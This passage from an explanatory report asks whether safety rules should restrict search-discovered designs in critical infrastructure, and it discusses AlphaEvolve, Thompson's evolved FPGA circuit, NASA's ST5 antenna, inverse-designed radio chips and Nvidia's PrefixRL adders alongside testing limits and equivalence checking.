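# Whether safety requirements should limit the use of search-discovered designs in critical infrastructure

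## What search-discovered designs are and what safety rules ask of a design

A search-discovered design is a circuit, program, controller or algorithm that an automatic search selected after scoring many candidates, rather than one an engineer worked out step by step. The practice goes back to the 1980s, and coding agents built on large language models have recently made it much easier to apply. Google runs search-discovered code in its data centres and has put a search-discovered circuit into its chips. Google Cloud now offers the system that found these designs to other companies, and lists load balancing in the energy industry among its possible uses.

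Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would endanger people or cut off an essential service. It includes power grids, gas pipelines, water treatment, railways, air traffic control and nuclear plants. Much of it depends on safety-critical systems, which the US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines as systems whose malfunction can harm users, the public or the environment. Regulators approve a design for these systems only with evidence that it is safe. Much of that evidence relies on a designer who can explain why each part is there, and a design found by search may have no one who can explain it.

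Regulators could restrict a design because a search produced it (a limit by origin). They could require a specified kind of verification for every design, whoever or whatever produced it (a limit by evidence). They could allow a design only where other components prevent harm if it fails (a limit by role). They could also apply the existing rules and add nothing specific to search.

### The search loop

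The methods share a loop. The search proposes a candidate, an evaluator (a program, a simulator or a physical test) scores it, and the search keeps the better candidates and varies them to produce the next proposals. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, is a clear example. The user supplies a working program, however crude, with marks around the blocks that may change, and an evaluation function that gives any candidate one or more scores, where higher is better (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaEvolve*). Each round then runs as follows.

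1. The system draws a parent program from its database, along with a few other past programs as inspiration.
2. It writes these into a prompt for a language model, together with their scores.
3. The model returns an edit: lines to find in the parent, and lines to put in their place.
4. The system applies the edit and runs the evaluator on the result.
5. The new program goes into the database with its scores.

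The database keeps varied candidates as well as high-scoring ones, because a search that only improves its current best tends to get stuck. To save time, users can arrange tests in a cascade, running the harder ones only on candidates that pass the easier ones.

The search optimises only what the evaluator measures. If the task is to find the largest graph with some property, the evaluator runs the evolved code, checks that the graph has the property and returns its size. Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* recommends three gates for practical work. The first gives code that does not compile a very large fixed penalty. The second runs functional tests and scores the candidate by the share it passes, so that the search can build on partly correct programs. The third gate then measures performance. The documentation calls the second gate "verification",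 but safety engineers reserve that word for something much stronger.

According to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*, the customer has to build all this. That is not easy. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, reports that expert users spent many months discovering the hidden constraints that would steer the system toward valid solutions.

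Search methods differ in where their proposals come from and in what they can guarantee about the result. Exhaustive search gives the strongest guarantee. In 1987 Henry Massalin introduced superoptimisation, the search for the best possible machine code for a given function. *Superoptimization of WebAssembly Bytecode* (2020) describes the method, which generates every program over a chosen set of instructions, shortest first, and stops at the first one that does the same job as the original. If the equivalence check is sound, no shorter program using those instructions does the same job. But the number of programs grows exponentially with length, and with 50 choices per line there are about 10^17 programs of ten lines. Exhaustive optimisation can also compute the best action for every state of a mathematical model, which is roughly how engineers produced the aircraft collision-avoidance logic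 ACAS X. The guarantee then covers the model, and applies to real air traffic only as far as the model resembles it.

Random and evolutionary searches give up the guarantee of finding the best design so that they can explore more complex ones. In *Stochastic Superoptimization*, Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken (2012) made random changes to machine code, guided by a cost function that combined correctness and speed. Their method sacrificed completeness but reached programs well beyond the range of earlier superoptimisers. AlphaEvolve is also a search of this kind. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) places it among systems that select without training, meaning that only the language model's prompts change between rounds, not the model itself.

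In reinforcement learning, each score adjusts the neural network that proposes designs, so its later guesses improve. DeepMind's AlphaTensor found matrix-multiplication schemes this way, and its AlphaDev found short sorting programs. *A New Gap Sequence for Shellsort* (2026) notes that learning replaced blind enumeration in both systems, but "not with a learned definition of correctness"; algebra or tests still judged the output. Learning also doesn't provide the guarantee of an exhaustive search that no better design exists. AlphaDev's developers published a 17-instruction program for sorting three numbers and stated that none shorter existed, but *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (Neri, 2023) presented one with 14.

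Reinforcement learning has a second use that matters more for safety. In control problems, the trained network is often the design itself. It stays in the control loop after the search ends and turns sensor readings into actions, whereas a sorting program that a network found contains no network.

The record of an evolutionary search is a poor substitute for a design history. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) covers 121 runs of four systems like AlphaEvolve, with 10,672 distinct programs. Each run had 100 rounds, but the winning program was typically only four to six steps removed from the starting program, and most of the other rounds went into branches that did not lead to it. The most common edit was retuning a number. About 30% of the lines the searches added were identical to lines they had deleted earlier.

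Language models write comments on their edits. For example, one of AlphaEvolve's changes to a matrix program adds random noise, with a comment that this is "to help with exploration". But the evaluator scores only what the code does, and nothing in the loop checks whether the comment is correct. A newer system, *AgenticEvolve* (2026), gives the model a second file for investigating hypotheses but scores only the candidate program. Records of these experiments might one day help a safety reviewer, who would have to check them like any other claims.

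### Hard to explain, hard to test, hard to prove

Critics call these designs black boxes, which runs together three difficulties that can occur separately.

A design can be hard to explain but easy to check. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs. The result is a list of coefficients with no explanation of why they work. But a computer can prove in moments that the method works for every pair of matrices, by expanding the 48 products, collecting the terms, and checking that 4,096 coefficients exactly match the definition of matrix multiplication. Testing also works well, because a wrong coefficient would give a wrong answer for almost any matrices chosen at random.

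A 64-bit adder is hard to test but easy to understand. It has 2^128 possible pairs of inputs, and testing them all at a billion a second would take about 10^22 years. Any sample of practical size would almost certainly miss a fault that affects only one pair. The explanation of how the adder works is the column addition that children learn at school. The proof follows the same steps, showing that if the carry into a position is right, the digit and the carry out are right too.

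A thermostat that turns the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21 is easy to explain, and a week in winter tests it well enough for a living room, but it is hard to prove correct. Proving that the room will never drop below 18 degrees would take an accurate mathematical model of the walls, the draughts and how people use the windows. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) make the general point in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, which may not match the world.

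Large neural networks tend to suffer from all three difficulties at once. The National Academies' committee notes that it is unclear how to specify that an image contains a car, and that current proof methods do not scale to big networks, so verification has to fall back on testing. But some searches produce designs that are easier to inspect. Google preferred AlphaEvolve to deep reinforcement learning for finding a rule to assign jobs to machines in its data centres, partly because the result was short, readable code. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports that the search programs AlphaEvolve evolved were hard to interpret, although mathematicians could analyse the objects those programs found. The kind of design a search produces is therefore a better guide to which difficulties to expect than the fact that it came from a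 search.

### How safety engineers judge a design

Safety engineers list a system's hazards, estimate how likely and how severe each one is, and choose safeguards, which then become requirements for the design. No system has zero risk, so engineers aim to reduce the risk until it is tolerable, meaning that society accepts it in that setting.

A specification is a precise statement of what a design must and must not do. Verification means showing that the design meets its specification, whether by test, analysis or proof. Validation means checking that the system is fit for its purpose, which is a separate step because a design can fully meet a bad specification. AlphaEvolve's users had a validation problem when they were looking for constraints they had forgotten to state. A formal proof is a mathematical argument, checked by computer, that a model of the design meets its specification for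 every allowed input. Equivalence checking is a form of proof which shows that two circuits or programs give the same output for every allowed input. It suits search particularly well because a trusted older design can serve as the specification for its unfamiliar replacement.

Certification is a regulator's decision, based on evidence, that a system may be used in a stated role. The amount of evidence the regulator requires depends on the system's integrity level, a grade based on how bad a failure would be. *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems* (Ladkin, 2011) describes the industrial standard IEC 61508 as covering nearly everything except avionics and medical equipment. The standard has four safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4. Traffic lights might need SIL 1. For equipment in continuous operation, SIL 4 means fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. Aviation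 has its own grades, called design assurance levels (DAL), and the nuclear industry sorts equipment into safety classes.

Engineers also trace each requirement to the parts of the design that meet it, and each part back to a requirement. Suppose a reactor must shut down within two seconds of a fall in coolant pressure. Engineers trace that requirement to one for the software (compare the pressure with a limit every 50 milliseconds), then to the lines of code that implement it, then to the tests that exercise those lines. Tracing back from the code shows whether every line serves a requirement. A line that serves none is suspect, because it may do something nobody asked for.

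Tracing a design to its requirements is harder without a designer. Someone who writes a line of code for a purpose can record that purpose, whereas a search establishes only that the line was in the program that scored best. Pelleriti and colleagues built a tool that recovers part of the trace afterwards by removing components from an evolved program and rerunning the evaluator to see what each one contributed. But this links a component to the score, which is not a safety requirement. The difficulty also depends on how detailed the trace has to be. A whole multiplier circuit traces easily to the requirement "multiply these two numbers", but its individual gates may not trace to any particular requirement.

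### What testing can establish

One way around all this would be to forget the reasons and run the thing for long enough. For modest targets that works. Suppose a system fails at random at a constant rate of *r* per hour. The chance that it runs for *T* hours without failing is e^(−rT). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is no worse than *r*, the test must be long enough that a system failing at that rate would have had at most a 5% chance of surviving it:

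e^(−rT) ≤ 0.05, so T ≥ ln(20)/r ≈ 3/r.

For equipment that acts only when called on, such as an emergency shutdown system, *n* is the number of demands. If the equipment fails each demand with probability *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* demands is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 0.05 at *n* ≈ 3/*p*.

| Target | Failure-free testing needed for 95% confidence |
| --- | --- |
| 1 failure per 1,000 hours | 3,000 hours, or about 4 months |
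| 1 failure per 100,000 hours | 300,000 hours, or about 34 years |
| 1 failure per billion hours | 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years |
| 1 failure per 10,000 demands | about 30,000 demands |

The testing in the last row is feasible, since it takes three weeks at one simulated demand a minute. The third row would take a completely impractical amount of testing, yet its failure rate is the limit aviation sets for catastrophic failures. That limit is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini point out that one critical system failing at that rate would still have about a one in ten chance of causing a catastrophe somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

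*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examines ways to shorten the testing needed to demonstrate very low failure probabilities. Running many copies at once still takes too long. At a failure probability of one in a billion per ten-hour flight, 10,000 copies would take 114 years on average to show a single failure. Fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the improvement is also too slow. On one program with published failure data, the trend reached the target only after 23 fixes, and the 23rd bug alone would have taken about 340,000 years to appear.

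Another approach is redundancy, in which three teams each write a version of the program and the system takes a vote. If each version fails independently once in a million runs, and the system runs once a second, the probability of a wrong vote is about one in 100 million per hour. If the versions fail on the same inputs, it could be as bad as one in 100. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independent versions would produce. Butler and Finelli do allow an exception for a system that takes one input a day, which needs only 1.3 years of testing at a tenth of a second per test. The exception doesn't cover a flight-control computer, which takes ten inputs a second.

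Littlewood and Strigini reached the same limit by reasoning about what an observer should believe. An observer with no prior opinion who has watched a system run for some time without failure should give even odds that it will run that long again. Confidence in a billion hours of operation therefore requires either a billion hours without failure or strong grounds for confidence beforehand. A good development process could supply only limited grounds. Even if a method has succeeded ten times out of ten, their formula gives a one in twelve chance that it fails on the eleventh. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, and that merely following a standard in such a case may miss chances to reduce risk. He granted that quantification would probably not be practical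 in every case.

Search adds a difficulty because the formula assumes that the tests played no part in choosing the design. If a search covers 10,000 candidates, each wrong on one input in a hundred, with unrelated errors, any one of them has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of passing a thousand tests. But the chance that at least one passes is about one in three, and the search would then select a flawed design. Something similar happens in practice. When Pelleriti and colleagues rescored programs from programming contests on hidden tests, two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems. Fresh tests can correct for this. Before putting its scheduling rule into service, Google measured it on recent workloads that the search had not used. But even with fresh tests, a search-discovered design is still subject to the testing times in the table above, including the 342,000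 years.

Regulators have to decide on other grounds. The aviation guidance that Littlewood and Strigini quote sets no numerical target for software errors, because no available method could support one, and relies instead on evidence about the development process and analysis of the product. British nuclear guidance of the same period limited claims for safety-critical software to no better than one failure in 10,000 demands, so any further reliability had to come from separate equipment. Littlewood and Strigini thought process evidence fell far short of what the billion-hour figure requires, and they were writing about software written by people. A search-discovered design therefore lacks some of the process evidence, the record of what a designer meant, but it lacks no statistical guarantee that a human-made design would have. Regulators have to rely more on analysis and proof to assess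 it.

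## Evolved analogue hardware: a laboratory circuit, a satellite antenna and radio chips

Analysis and proof work best on digital designs. Every signal in a digital circuit is treated as 0 or 1, so an engineer can specify exactly what the circuit should do and use a computer to check that it does. Analogue hardware works with continuously varying voltages, currents and radio waves, and every mathematical model of it leaves something out. Engineers decide whether to accept an analogue part mainly by building and measuring it. For a part found by search, the strength of that evidence depends on how much of the operating range the measurements cover.

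### Thompson's tone discriminator

In the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, ran an evolutionary search directly on a silicon chip, without a simulator (Thompson, 1997, *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*). The chip was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a grid of simple logic cells whose functions and connections a computer can set by writing to the chip's memory. Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner of the 64 × 64 grid. A string of 1,800 bits set what each of the 100 cells did and which neighbours it took input from.

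The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one, holding its output at 5 volts for one and at 0 volts for the other. This would be trivial with a clock to time the waves, but Thompson supplied no clock and no components outside the chip. A signal crosses one cell in a few nanoseconds, so the circuit had to distinguish periods about 100,000 times longer than the delays of its own parts. Thompson writes that many people thought this couldn't be done.

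The search started from 50 random strings. A desktop computer loaded each one onto the chip, played the chip five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scored the string by the difference between the chip's average output voltages for the two tones. The best string went into the next generation unchanged. The other 49 came from recombining and mutating strings chosen by rank, with an average of 2.7 mutations each.

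An earlier version of the score checked only whether the output was above or below the voltage that separates 0 from 1. The search made no progress with it because small improvements did not raise the score. Thompson also had to calibrate the score so that a circuit that passed its input straight through to its output got zero. Without that correction, small measurement effects gave these useless circuits a score above zero, and the search got stuck on them.

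After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit's output looked perfect on an oscilloscope. He let the search run to 5,000 generations, which took 250,000 trials of five seconds each, or about two weeks. The intermediate circuits had produced waveforms that he thought would look absurd to a digital designer. A logic gate is a small amplifier with very high gain, and it behaves as logic only if designers follow rules that keep it at one extreme or the other. The search had no such rules and used whatever the amplifiers did.

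To find which cells mattered, Thompson then used a program that picked cells at random, froze their outputs at a constant value, and kept each freeze that did not lower the score. Only 32 cells turned out to be necessary. Several of these had no connected path to the output, yet freezing them made the circuit worse. Freezing one cell function whose output went nowhere degraded the circuit severely. He suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. A safety reviewer who traced the connections would have judged these cells unused, but removing them would have degraded the circuit.

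The circuit worked perfectly across the ten-degree range of temperatures that occurred in the laboratory during the search, roughly 26 to 36 °C. Thompson tested it outside that range by placing a 60-watt light bulb near the chip and, on a cool evening, opening all the windows. At 43 °C, the output for the 10 kHz tone occasionally dropped to 0 volts for a moment. At 23.5 °C, the output for the 1 kHz tone briefly jumped to 5 volts. Manufacturers typically rate commercial chips from 0 to 85 °C, so the evolved circuit was reliable over about an eighth of that range.

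The circuit's performance also depended on its location on the chip. When he loaded the final population into a different 10 × 10 region of the same FPGA, the best circuit's score fell by about 7%. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

### What a partial explanation was worth

Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell later tried to find out how the circuit worked by measuring its power consumption, routing internal signals out to the chip's pins, simulating it, and rebuilding it from separate components. The circuit performed worse on a second, nominally identical chip.

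Within 20 nanoseconds of the input going high, every part of the circuit settled into a fixed state and stayed there until the input dropped, 50 or 500 microseconds later. Within 200 nanoseconds of the drop, the output had responded correctly to the length of the pulse. Something on the chip had therefore timed the pulse while the circuit was in that fixed state. Neither the simulation nor the rebuilt version reproduced the effect. The researchers' best guess was that a tiny unintended capacitance charged or discharged slowly during the pulse, but they couldn't confirm it.

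They did explain the apparently unconnected cells. All of them lay on or beside the paths of a few signals whose exact delays were critical, and changing those delays in simulation caused the same kind of trouble as freezing the cells. More important for safety, they also showed that the circuit was very unlikely to change its behaviour after a long delay. Some circuits run normally for a long time and then switch abruptly to a different behaviour, which a five-second trial would almost never reveal, but this one returned to the same known state every time its input went high, at least a thousand times a second.

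An explanation can therefore be useful even if it is incomplete. Thompson and Layzell never identified the timing mechanism, but they understood enough to rule out one dangerous kind of failure, which testing could not have done. They could not say how the mechanism would change as the chip aged. For critical applications, they suggested putting such a circuit inside a simpler recovery system that would reset it when it failed. Engineers might be able to verify that recovery system formally. This amounts to limiting the role that the evolved circuit plays in the larger system.

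Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) reports that Layzell and Jon Bird, who evolved a set of oscillators, also found it hard to establish exactly how the circuits worked.

Thompson planned to make evolved circuits more tolerant by testing each candidate on about ten FPGAs from different batches, held at different temperatures and supply voltages. Each candidate's score would depend on how well it did on all of them. The chips would run in parallel, so the search would take no longer. He did not promise success, since no set of ten chips could cover every combination of conditions. An evolved circuit would also still need an acceptance test on chips that the search had not used.

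### The ST5 antenna

NASA's Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission launched three 25-kilogram satellites on 22 March 2006 to test new technology and measure how solar activity affects the Earth's magnetosphere. Linden, Hornby and colleagues, at NASA's Ames Research Center and elsewhere, used an evolutionary search to design one of the mission's antennas. It was the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

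The specification was short and numerical.

| Property | Requirement |
| --- | --- |
| Gain between 40° and 80° from the antenna's axis, all the way round | at least 0 dBic |
| Gain within 40° of the axis (added later) | at least −5 dBic |
| Standing wave ratio when transmitting, at 8,470 MHz | under 1.2 |
| Standing wave ratio when receiving, at about 7,209 MHz | under 1.5 |
| Size | within a cylinder 15.24 cm high and wide |
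| Mass | under 165 g |

Gain is the strength of the signal in a given direction. The unit dBic compares it with an ideal antenna that spreads circularly polarised waves equally in all directions, so 0 dBic means equal strength and −5 dBic means about a third of that strength. The standing wave ratio shows how much power the antenna reflects instead of radiating. A ratio of 1.2 means it reflects less than 1% of the power, and 1.5 means it reflects 4%.

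The search evolved small programs for bending wire, whose instructions either added a length of wire or turned about one of three axes. A simulator then calculated each antenna's gain in 5-degree steps. The first designs had four identical arms, and the better ones were in flight-qualification testing, according to Tech Briefs, when the requirements changed. NASA had moved the mission to a much lower orbit, where the satellites also had to send signals along the antenna's axis, and a symmetrical four-armed antenna sends nothing in that direction.

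Linden and colleagues switched to a single arm and ruled out branches, which they had found hard to build accurately. They also rewarded an even signal all the way round, because the satellites spun about 40 times a minute. In the most important directions, they set the target 2 dB above the specification and penalised each decibel of shortfall three times as heavily below the required minimum as above it. This favoured designs with some margin. Within a month of the change they had a new antenna, which looked like a bent paper clip.

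The mission had also hired a contractor, who used conventional methods to design a quadrifilar helix, an antenna made of four wires wound in a spiral. The evolved antenna took about three person-months to design and build, compared with about five for the contractor's. Each satellite carried two antennas, so Linden and colleagues compared pairs of antennas on a mock-up of the spacecraft.

| Pair of antennas | Efficiency |
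| --- | --- |
| Two conventional | 38% |
| One conventional, one evolved | 80% |
| Two evolved | 93% |

The evolved design also needed no phasing circuit, the extra electronics that feed the four wires of the helix in the right sequence, so it had fewer parts that could fail. Hornby, Lohn and Linden report that the best antennas from the first round, one from each of two search algorithms, had already outperformed the contractor's.

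Before launch, engineers measured the new antenna in an anechoic chamber at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, a room whose walls absorb radio waves so that only the direct signal reaches the instruments. The measurements confirmed that it met the specification. This evidence is much stronger than anything available for Thompson's circuit. Covering all the required directions at both frequencies, at the simulation's 5-degree spacing, would take about 2,400 measurements, which automatic equipment can easily make. The field is unlikely to behave unexpectedly between those points, because the antenna had to fit in a space about four wavelengths across and the field of such a small antenna changes smoothly with direction. Testing a 64-bit adder on some inputs gives no such assurance about the rest. The antenna is also a piece of wire with no memory, so its response does not depend on the signals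 it carried earlier.

The chamber test was also independent of the search. The search used a simulator to choose the design, and a physical measurement then checked it, whereas Thompson used the same chip for both steps. Linden's experience suggests that simulation and measurement usually agree for antennas. *JEM Engineering builds antenna for space*, in Microwave Journal, quotes him as saying that these odd-looking designs had nearly always performed as predicted the first time they were built.

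No one could say what each bend in the antenna was for, and NASA did not need to know. The stakes were also modest, because ST5 was a mission to test new technology, and an antenna failure would have lost data but would not have killed anyone.

### Radio chips designed backwards

Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton applies search to radio-frequency chips, which send and receive signals in phones, car radars and satellite links. Human designers usually start from a standard layout and adjust its dimensions until it performs well enough. The group's *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* describes the reverse procedure, called inverse design. The engineer specifies the electrical behaviour as scattering parameters, and software finds a shape of metal that produces it. These parameters give, for each frequency, how much of a signal entering one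 connection comes out of each of the others and how far its phase has shifted.

If the software divides a patch of chip into a 16 × 16 grid and makes each square either metal or bare, there are about 10^77 possible layouts, and simulating even one accurately is slow. According to *Generated Chip Designs Work in Mysterious Ways*, Emir Ali Karahan, Zheng Liu and colleagues in Sengupta's group and at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras trained a neural network to predict the scattering parameters directly from the layout. An evolutionary algorithm then varied the layouts and used the network's predictions to score them.

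The network approximates a simulator, which in turn approximates the physics of the chip. A search that tries enough layouts will tend to find ones whose performance the network overestimates. Fully simulating the winning design can reveal these errors, but only measuring a finished chip can show where the simulator itself is wrong.

The group's chips have performed well when measured. AInauten News' *AI Is Designing Radio Chips That Humans Couldn’t Even Imagine* (2026), which summarises an article by Sengupta in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, reports that an amplifier from 2023 covered 30 to 100 GHz and set records for bandwidth, output power and efficiency. Toohey's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones* (2026) quotes Sengupta as saying that its layout looked more like an arbitrary pattern or a QR code than the symmetrical structures engineers are used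 to. He said of such shapes in The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better."

He has also said that the method makes errors. *AI-driven designs reshape the future of wireless chip technology* reports his view that human experts still have to correct these errors and make sure the result works.

Other groups have measured similar chips and circuits in detail. In *Inverse Design of Compact and Wideband Inverted Doherty Power Amplifiers*, Zhou, Chang and colleagues (2026) used a neural network and a genetic algorithm to design the metal network that combines the outputs of an amplifier's transistors. Across the whole band from 1.9 to 2.5 GHz, the amplifier they built turned 51% to 63% of its supply power into radio signal at peak output, and 48% to 54% at a quarter of that output. Figures for the whole band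 are more useful to a reviewer than a record at one frequency. University of Waterloo's *Automated design framework delivers a GaN power amplifier* (2026) describes an amplifier for 3.2 to 4.3 GHz that researchers also built and tested, with matching networks evolved without any template.

Coding agents now work in this field too. In *TACS-RF*, Nagulu (2026) had the language model Claude Opus 4.8 use standard chip-design software to design a transmitter for 240 to 251 GHz, with some human help. The reported output of about 3 to 4 milliwatts comes from detailed models of the layout and has not yet been confirmed by measuring a chip. For a safety reviewer, the design is at the same stage as the ST5 antenna before it was built.

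Designing a chip is also becoming much faster than making and measuring one. The Princeton group can now produce a manufacturable layout in about six minutes, according to TechNews' *普林斯頓大學用 AI 設計射頻晶片，數月流程壓縮至 6 分鐘* (2026), but making the chip still takes months. Anyone who wants to save time will therefore be tempted to build fewer prototypes.

ZME Science warns that unexplained chips could fail in unforeseen ways in medical devices, vehicles and communication systems. The worry seems overstated for the strange-looking metal itself, but more justified for a complete amplifier. The metal, like the antenna, is passive and has a smooth response, which an engineer can measure across the band without knowing why the shape works. In an amplifier, transistors add energy to the signal, and if some of it leaks back to the input, the amplifier can start to oscillate, perhaps at a frequency far outside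 its working band. Engineers test conventional amplifiers for this too, but they have less idea where to look in an unfamiliar layout, so they need to test a wider range of frequencies, power levels and loads.

### How much measurement is enough

Nobody tested Thompson's first circuit over the full range of conditions in which such a chip might be used, though such a test would have been feasible. An engineer could run the circuit for five seconds on each of 20 chips at every combination of 18 temperatures from 0 to 85 °C and five supply voltages. Those 1,800 trials would take two and a half hours, plus the time for the chips to warm up and cool down. Running the same test on all 250,000 candidates, one trial at a time, would have taken 71 years. This is why a search often has to use a narrow evaluator, but the acceptance test can be much broader because it covers only one design.

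Even if the circuit worked on all 20 of 20 chips, an engineer could be 95% confident only that it would fail on fewer than about 14% of chips, by the same arithmetic that applies to demands on a shutdown system. The engineer would have to test every copy before relying on it.

Conventional digital designs mostly avoid this problem because the manufacturer guarantees how fast each cell switches over a stated range of temperatures and voltages, and a design that follows the digital rules needs no other guarantee. Thompson's circuit depended on coupling between neighbouring cells and on some small effect that nobody has identified. No data sheet covers either, so the manufacturer could change both in the next batch and still meet its specifications.

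Searching in simulation gives some protection, since a design can exploit only the effects the simulator includes. The simulator may still have errors, but measuring the finished part should reveal them. Variation between copies also seems manageable for passive structures. FAMU-FSU College of Engineering's *Engineering Researchers Use AI and 3D Printing to Reinvent Microwave Circuit Design* says that inverse-designed microwave devices keep their performance despite small manufacturing differences.

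A limit based on a design's origin would treat the ST5 antenna and Thompson's circuit alike, because an evolutionary search produced both. A limit based on test evidence could instead require measurements over the whole stated operating range, on copies not used in the search. The antenna had essentially that evidence. Thompson's circuit would have failed on temperature alone, which could be tested with a light bulb and an open window.

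## Arithmetic circuits found by search and checked by equivalence proof

Google and Nvidia have both put arithmetic circuits found by search into their chips. Unlike the radio chips, these circuits are digital, so a computer can often prove them correct for every input even if nobody can explain the design.

### Google's TPU circuits

Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) are chips for training and running AI models, and much of their work is multiplying matrices. In May 2025 Google announced that AlphaEvolve had improved an arithmetic circuit that TPUs use for this. Engineers had already optimised the circuit heavily, and the goal was to reduce its area and power consumption without changing what it computes. AlphaEvolve edited the circuit's code in Verilog, the standard language for describing chip designs, and found a simple change that removed unnecessary bits. Novikov and colleagues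 wrote that the change had to pass "robust verification methods" and that Google had integrated it into an upcoming TPU.

Google's synthesis tools, which turn Verilog into logic gates, independently found the same improvement later in the design process, so the rewrite was less novel than it may seem.

A year later, Novikov and colleagues described AlphaEvolve as a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. They quoted Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, as saying it had proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into the silicon. That sounds like more than removing some unneeded bits, but Google has not said whether Dean meant a different circuit.

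Google has published neither the circuits nor the savings in area and power. It also hasn't named its verification methods, which is the most important gap for a safety reviewer. If engineers proved that the counterintuitive circuit was equivalent to a trusted one, its strangeness doesn't affect whether it computes the right answers. If they relied on simulation, they had to guess which inputs might cause trouble, which is harder with an unfamiliar design. In Sequoia Capital's *DeepMind’s Pushmeet Kohli on AI’s Scientific Revolution*, Kohli, a vice president of research at DeepMind, says that AlphaEvolve suits problems with an evaluator that its users really trust. Google's announcements don't show how far outsiders should trust the evaluator used for these circuits.

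### Nvidia's adders

Nvidia has published much more about its search-discovered adders. The difficult part of fast addition is the carry. In the method children learn, each column waits for the carry from the column to its right, so an adder built that way is small but slow. Faster adders work on groups of columns at the same time. For each group, the circuit computes *g*, which is 1 if the group produces a carry by itself, and *p*, which is 1 if it would pass on a carry from the right. It then combines neighbouring groups, here a left group 1 and a right group 2:

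(g₁, p₁) ∘ (g₂, p₂) = (g₁ or (p₁ and g₂), p₁ and p₂)

The combined group produces a carry if the left half produces one, or if the right half produces one and the left half passes it on. Combining groups is associative, meaning that (x ∘ y) ∘ z equals x ∘ (y ∘ z). The circuit can therefore group the columns in many ways, which changes its size and speed but not the carries.

A 64-bit adder has up to 2^1953 possible groupings. *PrefixRL* (Roy, Raiman and colleagues, 2022) used reinforcement learning to search them, starting from one of two simple, well-known adders and adding or removing one combining step at a time. If a change left another step without an input it needed, the program put the missing step back. A synthesis tool then turned the design into gates, and the reward was the reduction in area and delay. The 64-bit search took 500,000 steps and about five days of parallel computing.

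At equal delay, the best 32-bit adders took up to 16.0% less area than earlier designs, and the best 64-bit adders up to 30.2% less. The largest savings occurred at very short delays, and over much of the range the 32-bit saving was only 2 to 8 percentage points. When the designs were tested with a commercial synthesis tool instead of the search's own software, using an industrial 8-nanometre process, they were smaller and faster than the tool's own adders at every delay target except the shortest. Roy and colleagues left power consumption for later work. Nvidia's Hopper graphics processors contain nearly 13,000 instances of AI-designed circuits, according to ALLPCB, an electronics website.

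The search for these adders could move only among legal groupings, so a poor evaluator could make them inefficient but not incorrect. Roy and colleagues also trained the search with a simple formula for area and delay instead of the synthesis tool. The resulting adders scored better than all earlier ones on that formula, but after synthesis some older designs were both smaller and faster. AlphaEvolve, by contrast, edits Verilog text, where a small change can alter what the circuit computes, so Google has to check correctness separately.

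### How the check works

An equivalence check compares a new circuit with a trusted old one in four steps.

1. Connect both circuits to the same inputs.
2. Compare each output of the old circuit with the matching output of the new one, using a gate that gives 1 when the two differ.
3. Combine the results into a single signal that is 1 if any pair of outputs differs.
4. Translate everything into a logical formula and ask a solver for an input that makes this signal 1.

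If the solver finds an input for which the two circuits produce different outputs, an engineer can confirm the difference by running both circuits on that input in a simulator. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the circuits are equivalent.

Trying every input works only for narrow circuits. The times below assume a computer that tests a billion pairs of numbers a second.

| Width of each number | Pairs to test | Time needed |
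| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 bits | 65,536 | under a millisecond |
| 16 bits | 4.3 billion | 4 seconds |
| 32 bits | 1.8 × 10^19 | 585 years |
| 64 bits | 2^128, or 3.4 × 10^38 | 10^22 years |

A solver checks many inputs at once instead of one at a time. It tries a value for one signal and works out what follows for the others. When it reaches a contradiction, it records the combination of values responsible and never tries that combination again, which can rule out trillions of inputs.

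*A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) lists equivalence checking between the designer's description and the resulting gates as an ordinary part of chip design. Synthesis tools rearrange logic automatically, and nobody writes down a reason for each gate they produce. Chip designers have long accepted this because they can check the result. Under a strict limit based on a design's origin, it would be hard to distinguish AlphaEvolve's rewrite from the identical change that the synthesis tools made.

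### An unneeded bit and a hidden assumption

A proof that bits can be removed from a circuit depends on which inputs the circuit can receive. For example, an adder for two 4-bit numbers accepts inputs from 0 to 15, so the sum can reach 30 and needs five output bits. If neither input ever exceeds 7 in a particular chip, the sum never exceeds 14, which fits in four bits, and the fifth bit is always 0. A search that rewards small area will then remove the fifth bit.

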